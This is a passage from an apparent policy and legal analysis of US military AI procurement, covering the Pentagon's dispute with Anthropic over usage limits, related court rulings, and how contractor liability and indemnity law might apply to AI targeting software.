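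The armed forces can answer that delay is also dangerous. An enemy that learns to fool a drone will keep doing so until somebody updates the drone, which is why the directive requires weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly. Slow approval is also a problem. In November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance to reform the lengthy process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves.

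That last rule is important because it should stop suppliers from altering a targeting tool overnight without telling anyone. But approval is only reliable if the testing is thorough. Automated tests can rerun thousands of old cases in a few hours and catch much of what has got worse. New kinds of error take longer to find, and a 30-day target leaves little time to look for them. The department could reasonably keep the 30-day target for office software and drop it for any system that recommends military targets or attacks them.

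### What only the contractor knows

The company that trained a model knows which data it used, which tests the model failed and how its engineers responded. The directive requires weapons to use technology that the relevant staff can understand and audit. This requirement is hard to meet with a large commercial model, because even its makers can't fully explain how it reaches an answer.

The department is trying to depend less on its suppliers. The January memo requires programme managers to obtain enough documentation for another company to connect new parts without the main contractor's help. The September software instruction requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets that developers use to generate or test software. NSPM-11 orders agencies to hire AI specialists faster and to set up a reserve of outside experts.

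The armed forces can also argue that they don't need to know everything about a model to test it. They judge pilots by how they fly, without inspecting their brains, and they have combat data that no supplier can match. This is a good argument for narrow tasks, such as recognising one type of radar transmitter, where testers can try most of the conditions the weapon will meet. The software that looks for command posts can go wrong in far more ways. Testers will find the errors they think to look for, while the supplier's engineers may already know that the training data included very few houses that families had moved back into.

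## The case for letting suppliers set limits by contract

A supplier whose engineers know that their model makes dangerous mistakes could warn the army and leave the decision to its officers. It could also write a contract that bars the army from using the model for certain purposes. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, insisted on two such limits. The Pentagon instead demanded an "any lawful use" term, which lets the military use a supplier's AI for any purpose the law permits. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon excluded Claude from its systems. Two federal courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully.

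### What a developer knows

Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon in January 2026 that the company's proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". Anthropic did not think Claude could yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and a mistake could be very serious. In a public statement that February, Amodei called some uses "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

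Similarly, an aircraft maker sets a maximum take-off weight because it has seen the test results and knows roughly where the wing fails. Air forces don't usually treat this limit as an attempt to command them.

This argument works less well for surveillance. Anthropic did have a technical worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it also objected that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". That objection is an opinion about what the law should be, and training a model gives nobody special knowledge of that question. Anthropic could still decline to take part, as any business can turn down a job, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

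### What an elected government should decide

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the fate of the armed forces belonged to the President and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said more calmly that the military's rules and policies could not be left "in the hands of one private company" (quoted in Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*).

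Voters can't remove a company's chief executive as they can a president. A company can also change its mind about its limits, or be sold to somebody with different ones. A commander whose software came from five suppliers might have to remember five sets of rules, some of them stricter than the law of armed conflict. An officer under missile attack should not have to call a supplier for permission, but Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction.

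Anthropic said in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Michael's argument is convincing against a supplier that wants a say in individual operations, but weaker against a fixed limit that both sides know before they sign, because the government can refuse the terms and buy elsewhere.

It also assumes that elected representatives have decided what the military may do with AI. A commentary in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, points out that Congress has required some reporting but set no substantive rules on how the military may use AI. The "any lawful use" policy came from a memo by Hegseth, whom the President appointed.

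### From supplier to "supply chain risk"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but the two restrictions applied throughout. Even with these restrictions in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

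The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two.

In a January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, reads this in *Military AI Policy by Contract* as covering the safeguards that suppliers build into their models as well as the wording of their contracts.

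On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

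The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal decision followed on 3 March. In a supporting memo, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation, that it wanted to restrict the Pentagon more than the law did, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

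### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of them. On 9 March, Anthropic therefore sued both there and in a federal trial court in California.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The statute in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary when it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms" (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, 2026). By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into models it had delivered. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining reason was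 that it no longer trusted the company.

Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had given it no hearing beforehand. The government had argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without criticising it publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in force for two years and the Pentagon had not called them a security risk. The ruling cancelled the designation under that statute and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

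On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute covers acts that sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took "manipulate" in its neutral sense, to operate or control something skilfully. A court should therefore consider what Anthropic does and ignore why, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. The majority also said that courts owe the Pentagon more deference when it assesses national security. Ignoring motive makes some sense, because soldiers whose software won't carry out an order face the same problem whatever the supplier's reasons.

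Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon thought unreasonable.

Both courts could be right about their own statutes, since the wording differs. Their constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin found two violations, while the D.C. Circuit found none, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

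On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief in support (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant it.

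The September ruling stands for now. The Pentagon can bar Claude from its information systems and from its contractors' work on them, but after Lin's ruling, contractors can do unrelated business with Anthropic. Removing Claude has been slow. As of October, Toh and Mullins found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement.

### The firms that signed

In May 2026 eight other firms agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI "for lawful operational use". That wording sets the limit at what the law allows, as Hegseth wanted. Little is publicly known about the safeguards in these agreements. Toh and Mullins say only that the Pentagon's deals with other AI firms appear to give it more control over how it uses their models.

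More is known about the deal that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced within hours of Anthropic's designation. According to Tillipman, the disclosed wording allows any lawful use and deals with autonomous weapons and surveillance by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules "as they exist today". Keeping to the current rules could matter for autonomous weapons, because the President has since ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. But outsiders cannot check how this provision works without the full text.

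After a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment under which the military would not "intentionally" use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman notes that this wording might not cover information about Americans that the system gathers as a by-product of another task. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

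OpenAI's technical safeguards may matter more than the wording of its contract. The company says its models run only in the cloud, its own software monitors their use, and staff with security clearances are involved, so it could block a forbidden request. But the contract also allows any lawful use, and the disclosed terms don't settle what happens if the safeguards block a lawful request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped the government would tolerate the safeguards because the models were good.

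*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) partly explains why firms accept such terms. Bowne, a lawyer serving in the US armed forces, surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms that varied in size, age, location and experience of defence work. He then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their answers.

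The firms generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracts. They disliked fixed requirements and regulations that commercial customers don't impose. They preferred negotiable contracts that were awarded promptly and let them improve the product as they worked. The survey also asked about ethics, including how comfortable firms were with lethal uses of their technology, but Bowne argues that contract law and procurement practice are among the biggest obstacles.

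Firms that reject military work on principle may have been less likely to answer a survey about it. Bowne also finished the study in February 2023, before the Pentagon began using Claude and three years before Hegseth's memo. The "any lawful use" term is the kind of fixed requirement the firms disliked, but eight of them signed anyway. Perhaps a large customer can impose one unwelcome clause if the rest of the deal is good enough.

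### Can a supplier enforce its limits?

Suppose a supplier forbids the army to use its targeting software on records more than 90 days old. An officer gives the software year-old records, it flags a house where families now live, and an aircraft destroys it.

A supplier in Anthropic's position could not have stopped this. The District Court's order describes Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon as purely contractual. Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude, and cannot alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it. The supplier in the example might not learn about the strike until a newspaper reported it months later.

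The supplier would then have few remedies. Under an ordinary federal contract, as Tillipman explains, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. This supplier would struggle to show that it had lost money. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a type of deal that falls outside the main procurement rules and the usual law on contract disputes. Suppliers under these deals have only the remedies they negotiated. Bowne recommends wider use of other transactions because AI firms like the freedom to negotiate, but that freedom also leaves a supplier without standard protections if it negotiates badly.

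The supplier could threaten to withdraw its software, but that would come too late for the families and might not work. The Washington Post reported that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude running until it had a replacement, and Hegseth had already raised the Defense Production Act.

The control over software that OpenAI describes enforces a limit better than a written promise does, but the September ruling makes that control riskier for suppliers. If Henderson is right about what the majority's definition covers, a supplier that can block a request is easier to designate than one that can only object to it, which gives suppliers a reason to choose limits they can't enforce.

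### Outsiders and the next supplier

The families whose house the aircraft destroyed would probably never see the 90-day rule. Tillipman could not determine what kind of contract OpenAI had signed, let alone read all of it. Publicity can help, as it did when OpenAI changed its surveillance terms within days of the backlash, but people can object only to terms they know about.

The rule also would not normally give the families any rights. These agreements bind only their signatories, who can delete a safety clause without asking anyone else. Neither Anthropic's two restrictions nor OpenAI's disclosed terms provide for compensation to third parties.

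Anthropic's restrictions would not have covered the strike, because an officer approved it. The Washington Post reported that Claude was proposing targets in the Iran campaign through Maven, a targeting platform made by the data company Palantir. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both restrictions, they would largely not have applied to software that recommends targets to a person.

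A contractual restriction also disappears when the government changes supplier. The commentary in Lawfare argues that "only legislation creates constraints that survive" a change of supplier or president. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, and Altman expected at least one competitor to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. Anthropic has some leverage for now because Claude is hard to replace. But the Pentagon objects to that kind of dependence and will probably try to have several suppliers ready next time.

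### Contracts as a tool for the buyer

Contracts are more useful for safety when the government writes the limits itself. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that governments should use purchasing as well as weapons reviews to govern military AI, because purchasing lets them shape a system's design. An army could require targeting software to show the age of every record, or require the supplier to disclose which tests its model failed. It could check for both on delivery and refuse to pay if either was missing. It would also get much of the supplier's knowledge without giving the supplier a veto.

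This depends on what the buyer wants, and the present administration wants fewer restrictions. By March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had proposed a similar clause that would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of the supplier's own policies. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out that the Pentagon's terms can spread well beyond the military because it is the federal government's biggest technology buyer.

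Congress could put the important limits into law, which would bind every supplier and the Pentagon. For now, AI suppliers are in a similar position to rocket companies in January 1988, when the Air Force's model range agreement set the terms for launch losses ten months before a statute did.

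## The case for shielding military contractors from lawsuits and losses

The families whose house the aircraft destroyed cannot enforce the supplier's contract, but they might sue the supplier for negligence. They would rely on tort law, the law of civil injury, which each American state makes for itself. American courts have often rejected such suits against defence contractors, and the government can also promise to cover a contractor's losses. These protections, which judges and Congress developed for helicopters, warships and missiles, fit AI less well.

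Supporters of the protections argue that a contractor carries out decisions that belong to the government. If the army accepts a few more errors in return for a faster targeting tool, they say, a jury shouldn't be able to overrule it by making the supplier pay damages. Trials would also take officers away from their work to testify, and might expose secret plans. Some military risks may be too large or too unusual to insure. A company that had to bear them would either refuse the work or raise its price, passing the cost to the taxpayer.

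### The escape hatch

In April 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, because water pressure holds an outward-opening hatch shut, and that other equipment blocked the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

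In the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices held that federal law could protect the manufacturer, Sikorsky. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned from the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, with exceptions that include "discretionary" decisions, those that call for an official's judgment. Choosing the design of military equipment is such a decision, since it can mean giving up some safety for more combat effectiveness. Boyle's father therefore could not have sued the government for choosing the hatch. Scalia expected that if the father could sue Sikorsky for building it, defence companies would raise their prices to cover such suits, and the government would end up paying for them.

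The Court therefore barred suits over the design of military equipment when three conditions hold:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

These conditions make up the government contractor defence. The first two ensure that an official considered the disputed feature. Scalia added the third because a manufacturer might otherwise keep quiet about a danger, since it could lose the contract by disclosing the danger but would not be liable for withholding it.

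The defence also applies to lawsuits by third parties. Scalia's example was a civilian suing the maker of a fighter plane over engine noise. He gave two more examples to show the defence's limits. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer must still follow state law on safety features. If an official orders standard helicopters by model number, the government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open, so the manufacturer gets no protection.

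Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that government approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. He also pointed out that contractors had campaigned for years for a law shielding them from lawsuits, but Congress had not passed one.

### Does an AI model pass the test?

Suppose the army's contract for targeting software requires that 95 of every 100 buildings the software flags are command posts, and lets the supplier choose the method. This is a functional specification, much like the one for the air conditioner. If the supplier then trains the model on too few examples of houses that families have moved back into, no officer will have made that choice. A commercial model the army buys by name and version number is closer to the standard helicopter. Hegseth's order to field new commercial models within 30 days of release will make such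 purchases more common.

The army could write a more specific specification. Its officers might decide that the software should use records up to two years old, because newer ones are scarce, and include that rule. A suit over stale records would then challenge the officers' decision, and the defence should apply even if the supplier had suggested the rule. Sikorsky's opponents wanted to deny the defence to any contractor that played more than a minimal part in the design, unless it had warned of the risks and suggested alternatives. The Court refused because it did not want to discourage contractors from contributing their expertise.

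Conformity is harder to check for software that is right only most of the time than for a hatch, which either matches the drawing or doesn't. If the software flags 2,000 buildings and is right about exactly 95% of them, as the contract requires, it will still be wrong about 100. The destroyed house could be one of those 100, so it doesn't prove that the software fell short. The families would need the results for many other buildings to prove that, and only the army and the supplier are likely to have them. The 95% requirement therefore helps the supplier on conformity, although it may be too vague to count as a precise specification of the design.

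Courts also distinguish a design defect, which affects every copy of a product, from a manufacturing defect, which affects one badly made copy. The plaintiff in the Fifth Circuit's *Bailey v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1993), a case about a fatal aircraft accident, alleged both. Copies of an AI model are identical, so the closest equivalent to a manufacturing defect would be a mistake in training. If the specification listed a set of recent photographs for training and the engineers accidentally left them out, the software would not meet the specification.

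Of the conditions for protection, the duty to warn suits AI best. A supplier whose engineers know that the model handles reoccupied houses badly has to tell the army or lose its protection. But the duty covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a company that never tests its model on old records has nothing to disclose. Courts should not accept a general warning that "the model can make mistakes" as meeting the condition, because the army already knows that.

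Updates cause a further problem, because approval of one version of a model is little evidence of how later versions will behave. The Marine Corps could inspect a hatch once and know how it would open for the next 20 years, whereas a supplier might replace its model every three months. NSPM-11 requires the government to approve material changes, which would give suppliers an official approval to show a court for each new version. If the official had only run a standard set of tests, Brennan's complaint about rubber stamps would apply.

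The defence would therefore suit a targeting tool that the army had specified in detail, but it would be hard to claim for a general commercial model whose makers chose the data, training and tests.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, six days after the *Boyle* ruling, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. An Iran Air Airbus took off from nearby Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

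The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a computerised air-defence system built by private contractors. Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for negligence. They also sued companies that had worked on Aegis, including General Electric and RCA, claiming that defects in its design had contributed to the mistake. Their claim against the companies closely resembles the one the families in the bombed house might bring against a software supplier.

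They lost against both. The Federal Tort Claims Act has another exception, for claims arising from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war. In the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court held that this combatant activities exception did not require a declared war. It gave three main reasons for the exception:

- Congress did not want troops to hold back in battle for fear of being sued.
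- War has countless innocent victims, so it would make little sense to compensate only the few whom American negligence had harmed.
- Few Americans would want to punish servicemen for injuries they caused while trying to save their own lives.

The judges then extended the protection to the contractors. They reasoned that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against, and that a suit against the makers of Aegis would create such a duty. They therefore never asked whether the Navy had approved a precise specification for Aegis or whether the contractors had warned the Navy of any faults.

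The court's reasons are persuasive for the captain of the *Vincennes*, who had minutes to decide whether an aircraft was about to attack the ship, but weaker for the engineers who designed Aegis. More careful design years before the battle would not have made the crew hesitate, and might have helped them recognise an airliner. The court also rejected the argument that judges cannot review military decisions in a suit for damages, though one of the three judges disagreed.

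Supporters of the exception can reply that the victims' families did get money. In 1989 the State Department asked whether it could settle with the victims' countries using the Judgment Fund, a standing fund for claims against the government, and the Department of Justice advised that it could. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and under the court's *Settlement Agreement*, reached in 1996, the United States agreed to pay $131.8 million to settle this and other disputes. That sum included $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims. Briscoe reported for the Associated Press in *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet* that none of the money would go to Iran's government. The United States recorded its "deep regret", and the two countries agreed that the settlement would set no legal precedent.

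The payment came to about $249,000 for each victim, roughly a third of what the jury had awarded for Boyle's death. Securing it took more than seven years and a case between two governments, and the agreement required nothing from the companies that built Aegis.

### A wider shield, and its end

In *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009), the D.C. Circuit extended the protection from *Koohi*, which concerned a weapon system, to contractors who supplied people. Iraqis who had been detained at Abu Ghraib, an American military prison in Iraq, sued Titan, which supplied interpreters, and CACI, which supplied interrogators. They alleged that the contractors' staff had abused them or their relatives.

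The judges barred the state tort claims by two votes to one. They held that nobody could sue a contractor under state tort law for its part in combat if it was integrated into activities under the military's command. Judge Laurence Silberman called this "battle-field preemption", meaning that federal law displaces state tort law on the battlefield. The rule applied whether or not the military had ordered or allowed what the contractor did.

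Silberman expected contractors and the military to argue at trial over who was to blame, with soldiers as witnesses. A contractor might also have to satisfy the laws of 50 states, the District of Columbia and Iraq. The government could still prosecute contractors or penalise them under their contracts, and detainees could claim compensation from the Army. But Silberman acknowledged that the government had not prosecuted these contractors' staff or taken any action under the contracts. The Army did pay the lead plaintiff $5,000, even though its investigation indicated that nobody had interrogated or abused him. Other former detainees later won a jury verdict against CACI in a separate case, *Al Shimari*.

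Even under this broad rule, Silberman accepted that courts could still hear suits against contractors whose contracts specified only results. The Defense Department had said in 2008 that it does not control how such contractors work. A company that ran an AI targeting service for the army and promised only a certain accuracy might therefore have had no protection.

In April 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Fluor, an American company, provided services at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, and the military required it to hire as many Afghans as possible. One Afghan it hired, Ahmad Nayeb, was a Taliban operative. The military knew he had once been involved with the Taliban but approved him for work on the base. Fluor's staff let him borrow tools he didn't need, which he used to make a bomb. They were supposed to keep him in constant view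 outside his workplace, but on the day of the attack they lost track of him for nearly an hour. The explosion killed five people and fractured the skull of Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had stopped Nayeb to question him. Army investigators put most of the blame on Fluor.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, held that Hencely could sue because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the careless supervision. *Boyle* protects a contractor that followed the government's instructions, and Hencely accused Fluor of failing to follow them. Thomas also found that the constitutional war powers of Congress and the President had never barred all suits over wartime injuries. He cited an 1804 case in which the Court made a navy captain pay for seizing a Danish ship, even though he was following orders, because the orders were unlawful.

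*No Orders, No Preemption* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the change as a move from a categorical rule to one that depends on the contractor's conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's rule in *Saleh* no longer stands, but *Boyle* remains good law. Courts may also still dismiss a suit if the challenged act was really the military's own.

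It is less clear how much of *Koohi* is still good law. The Navy decided to fire at the airliner, and the relatives were suing over an attack by American forces, whereas Hencely was an American soldier on an American base. A court could still hold that contractors owe no duty of care to people under attack. But if the relatives could show that Aegis had departed from what the Navy ordered, a court would now find it harder to dismiss their claim simply because the accident happened in combat.

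For the targeting software, much would depend on the contract:

| What the army's contract required | Likely effect on a suit over stale records |
|---|---|
| The software must ignore records more than 90 days old, but a bug lets them through | The suit can probably survive this defence, because the supplier departed from its instructions |
| The software must use older records, because the army wants them | The defence probably applies, if the supplier warned of the dangers it knew about |
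| Nothing about the age of records | The defence probably fails, as it would for the air conditioner |

The families would still face other obstacles, such as proving that the software, rather than the officer who relied on it, caused the attack.

### What the dissenters feared

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in *Hencely* makes the strongest recent case for shielding contractors. Chief Justice John Roberts joined it, as did Brett Kavanaugh, who had joined Silberman's opinion in *Saleh* as an appeals judge. Alito pointed out that Fluor planned to blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base. Fluor's lawyers could demand secret documents and cross-examine commanders about the military's policy of hiring Afghans, which it had adopted for strategic reasons. A jury might have to judge that policy, possibly under Afghan law as it stood in 2016.

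Alito also raised a problem of fairness. Hencely cannot sue the military, so under South Carolina law Fluor might have to pay all his compensation even if the military was partly to blame. An AI supplier could likewise owe the whole amount even if a jury found that an officer's haste had contributed more to the attack than the software had. Reducing the contractor's share would be better than barring the suit, although victims would then need another way to recover the rest.

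Retired officers warned, in a brief that Alito quoted, that contractors would have to balance a commander's needs against "what a judge or jury might say years after the fact". This is a serious worry for a contractor taking orders in a war zone, but less so for a software company that has months to test a model before delivery.

The majority was less worried, partly because the Defense Department had warned contractors in 2008 not to expect "to avoid accountability to third parties for their own actions". The Trump administration nevertheless supported Fluor. Thomas thought the case might be a good one for Congress to address. Congress could restore the wider protection by statute, and it already protects contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme from such suits.

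Within a week of the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were expected to reconsider their risks and prices. Higher prices would support Scalia's prediction that the government pays in the end. They would also put some of the cost of accidents into the defence budget, where Congress can see it.

### When the government promises to pay

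A contractor that loses or settles a lawsuit may be able to have the government pay. Two laws allow the Pentagon to indemnify contractors against risks that the contract names as unusually hazardous. The SAFETY Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, instead limits how much sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology can owe. It has its own subpart in *FAR Part 50* (2025), part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules.

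| | Public Law 85-804 | Section 3861 of title 10 | SAFETY Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The head of the department, such as the Secretary of the Navy | The Secretary of the military department | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Which work | Contracts connected with national defence | Military research and development contracts | Approved anti-terrorism technology |
| Must the contract define an unusually hazardous risk? | Yes, or a nuclear one | Yes | No |
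| What the government covers | Third-party claims and damage to the contractor's or the government's property | Third-party claims and damage to the contractor's property | Nothing |
| Main exclusions | Insured losses, insurance deductibles, lost profits and some losses from wilful misconduct | Insured losses and losses that don't arise directly from the work | Harm from anything other than an act of terrorism |
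| Cap | None stated | None stated | The seller owes no more than the insurance it must hold |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special procedures for unusually hazardous or nuclear risks* (2002) requires a contractor requesting indemnity under Public Law 85-804 to define the risk, explain how the work would expose it to that risk and list its insurance. If the department agrees, the contract includes that definition and a standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984). The contractor can extend the indemnity to its subcontractors only with the contracting officer's written approval. If the contractor later reduces its insurance, the government does not cover the difference. The agency head must find each payment "just and reasonable".

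The clause is more lenient on wilful misconduct than launch law is. A launch company guilty of it loses the government's help with third-party claims. If a defence contractor's senior managers are guilty of it, the contractor loses cover for its own property and for the government's claims against it, but the government still pays third parties. This is better for the victims, though taxpayers may pay for the contractor's misconduct.

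Section 3861, in the U.S. Code's *Research and Development Contracts*, is narrower. It could cover damage from a prototype that crashed into a house during a test flight, but not damage from a finished weapon bought under an ordinary production contract. The money can come from the contract, from unspent research funds or from a special appropriation. The section states no cap, so in practice payments are limited by what those sources can provide.

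The SAFETY Act would rarely help the supplier of a battlefield system, because it applies to acts of terrorism, which in most cases must cause harm in the United States. It could cover AI that detects hostile drones at a stadium. If the seller had to carry $50 million of insurance and the system missed an attack that led to $300 million of claims against the seller, the victims could recover no more than $50 million from the seller. For some approved products, courts also presume that the government contractor defence applies unless the seller obtained approval through fraud or wilful misconduct. Under launch law, by contrast, victims keep their full claim against whoever is liable.

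An indemnity covers claims against the contractor but does not create a right to compensation, so the families get nothing from it if *Boyle* bars their suit. Under Public Law 85-804, it can still cover the contractor's reasonable legal costs, so the government could end up paying to defeat the families' claim. *Hencely* makes indemnities more valuable to contractors because more claims can now succeed.

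### How often the Pentagon agrees

In 2021 Congress told the Pentagon to check whether its departments were handling requests for indemnity consistently. Lawmakers feared that inconsistent decisions might delay advanced weapons. In July 2022 LaPlante (2022), then the under secretary responsible for buying weapons, sent Congress the results, which covered October 2018 to April 2022.

Contractors had made 76 requests, of which 13 were still pending. The Pentagon had approved 59 of the other 63, or 94%. The requests fell into these groups:

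| Type of product or programme | Requests |
|---|---|
| High-energy propellants | 22 |
| Rocket propulsion | 20 |
| Hypersonic weapons | 5 |
| Classified programmes that insurers could not assess | 0 |
| Anything else | 29 |

Nearly 30 of the approvals were for commercial airlines that fly military missions. The FAA's war-risk insurance does not cover every loss on those flights, so the indemnity covers the rest. This is good evidence that some firms need government cover to do military work.

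The evidence for shielding missile makers is weaker. The Navy refused requests for indemnity from General Dynamics Electric Boat and Lockheed Martin for work on Tomahawk cruise missiles and a planned hypersonic missile. It saw no nuclear or other unusually hazardous risk, and believed that contractors could buy adequate insurance for the Tomahawk. It had kept indemnifying Tomahawks until 2018, although it finished retiring the nuclear version in 2015. The Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also said that other contractors had found commercial insurance for the same or similar hypersonic programmes, so a contractor's claim that nobody will insure its work needs checking.

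LaPlante's report mentions no indemnity requests for AI or autonomy, and the Army, which would have bought the targeting software in the example, had received no requests of any kind. The airlines probably account for nearly all of the 29 requests under "anything else". The report's figures stop in April 2022, before the Pentagon began using large commercial models, and a later indemnity for military AI could be in one of the many AI contracts whose terms are secret.

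It is also unclear whether a targeting error could qualify as an unusually hazardous risk. Neither indemnity law defines the term, so a contract could include "mistaken identification of a target". For the 2022 review, however, Congress used a list of physical dangers: burning, explosion, detonation, flight or surface impact, and the release of toxic or hazardous material. Software that flags the wrong house does not itself do any of these things, although the bomb dropped on the house does. Officials would also want to know whether the supplier could buy insurance. Secrecy might make that difficult, because an insurer cannot easily price a risk it is not allowed to examine. Industry had raised this problem by 2022, but no contractor had yet requested indemnity because of it.

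### Protection without a licence

A launch company has to meet public safety limits and hold a set amount of insurance before the government promises to help with third-party claims. A defence contractor can get an indemnity without doing either.

Executive Order 10789, which implements Public Law 85-804, directs officials to consider the availability, cost and terms of private insurance but sets no minimum amount of coverage. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which supervises contractors for the Pentagon, sends safety managers to inspect their sites. These managers can advise officials to demand more safety measures before granting an indemnity, but LaPlante lists the inspections as a "best practice", not a requirement. The inspections concern the contractor's own safety programme, so they might prevent an explosion in a rocket factory but would be unlikely to reveal how often a model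 mistakes a home for a command post.

One reason for the looser approach is that the Pentagon buys everything from submarines to airline flights, and a single insurance formula would not suit them all. Another is that it can write safety requirements into each contract, which the FAA cannot do for a private satellite launch. But those requirements may be secret, and the Pentagon can relax them when it wants a system quickly. The present rules would already let an official require a tested error rate and a minimum amount of insurance before indemnifying an AI supplier.

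## The case for making contractors pay for harm

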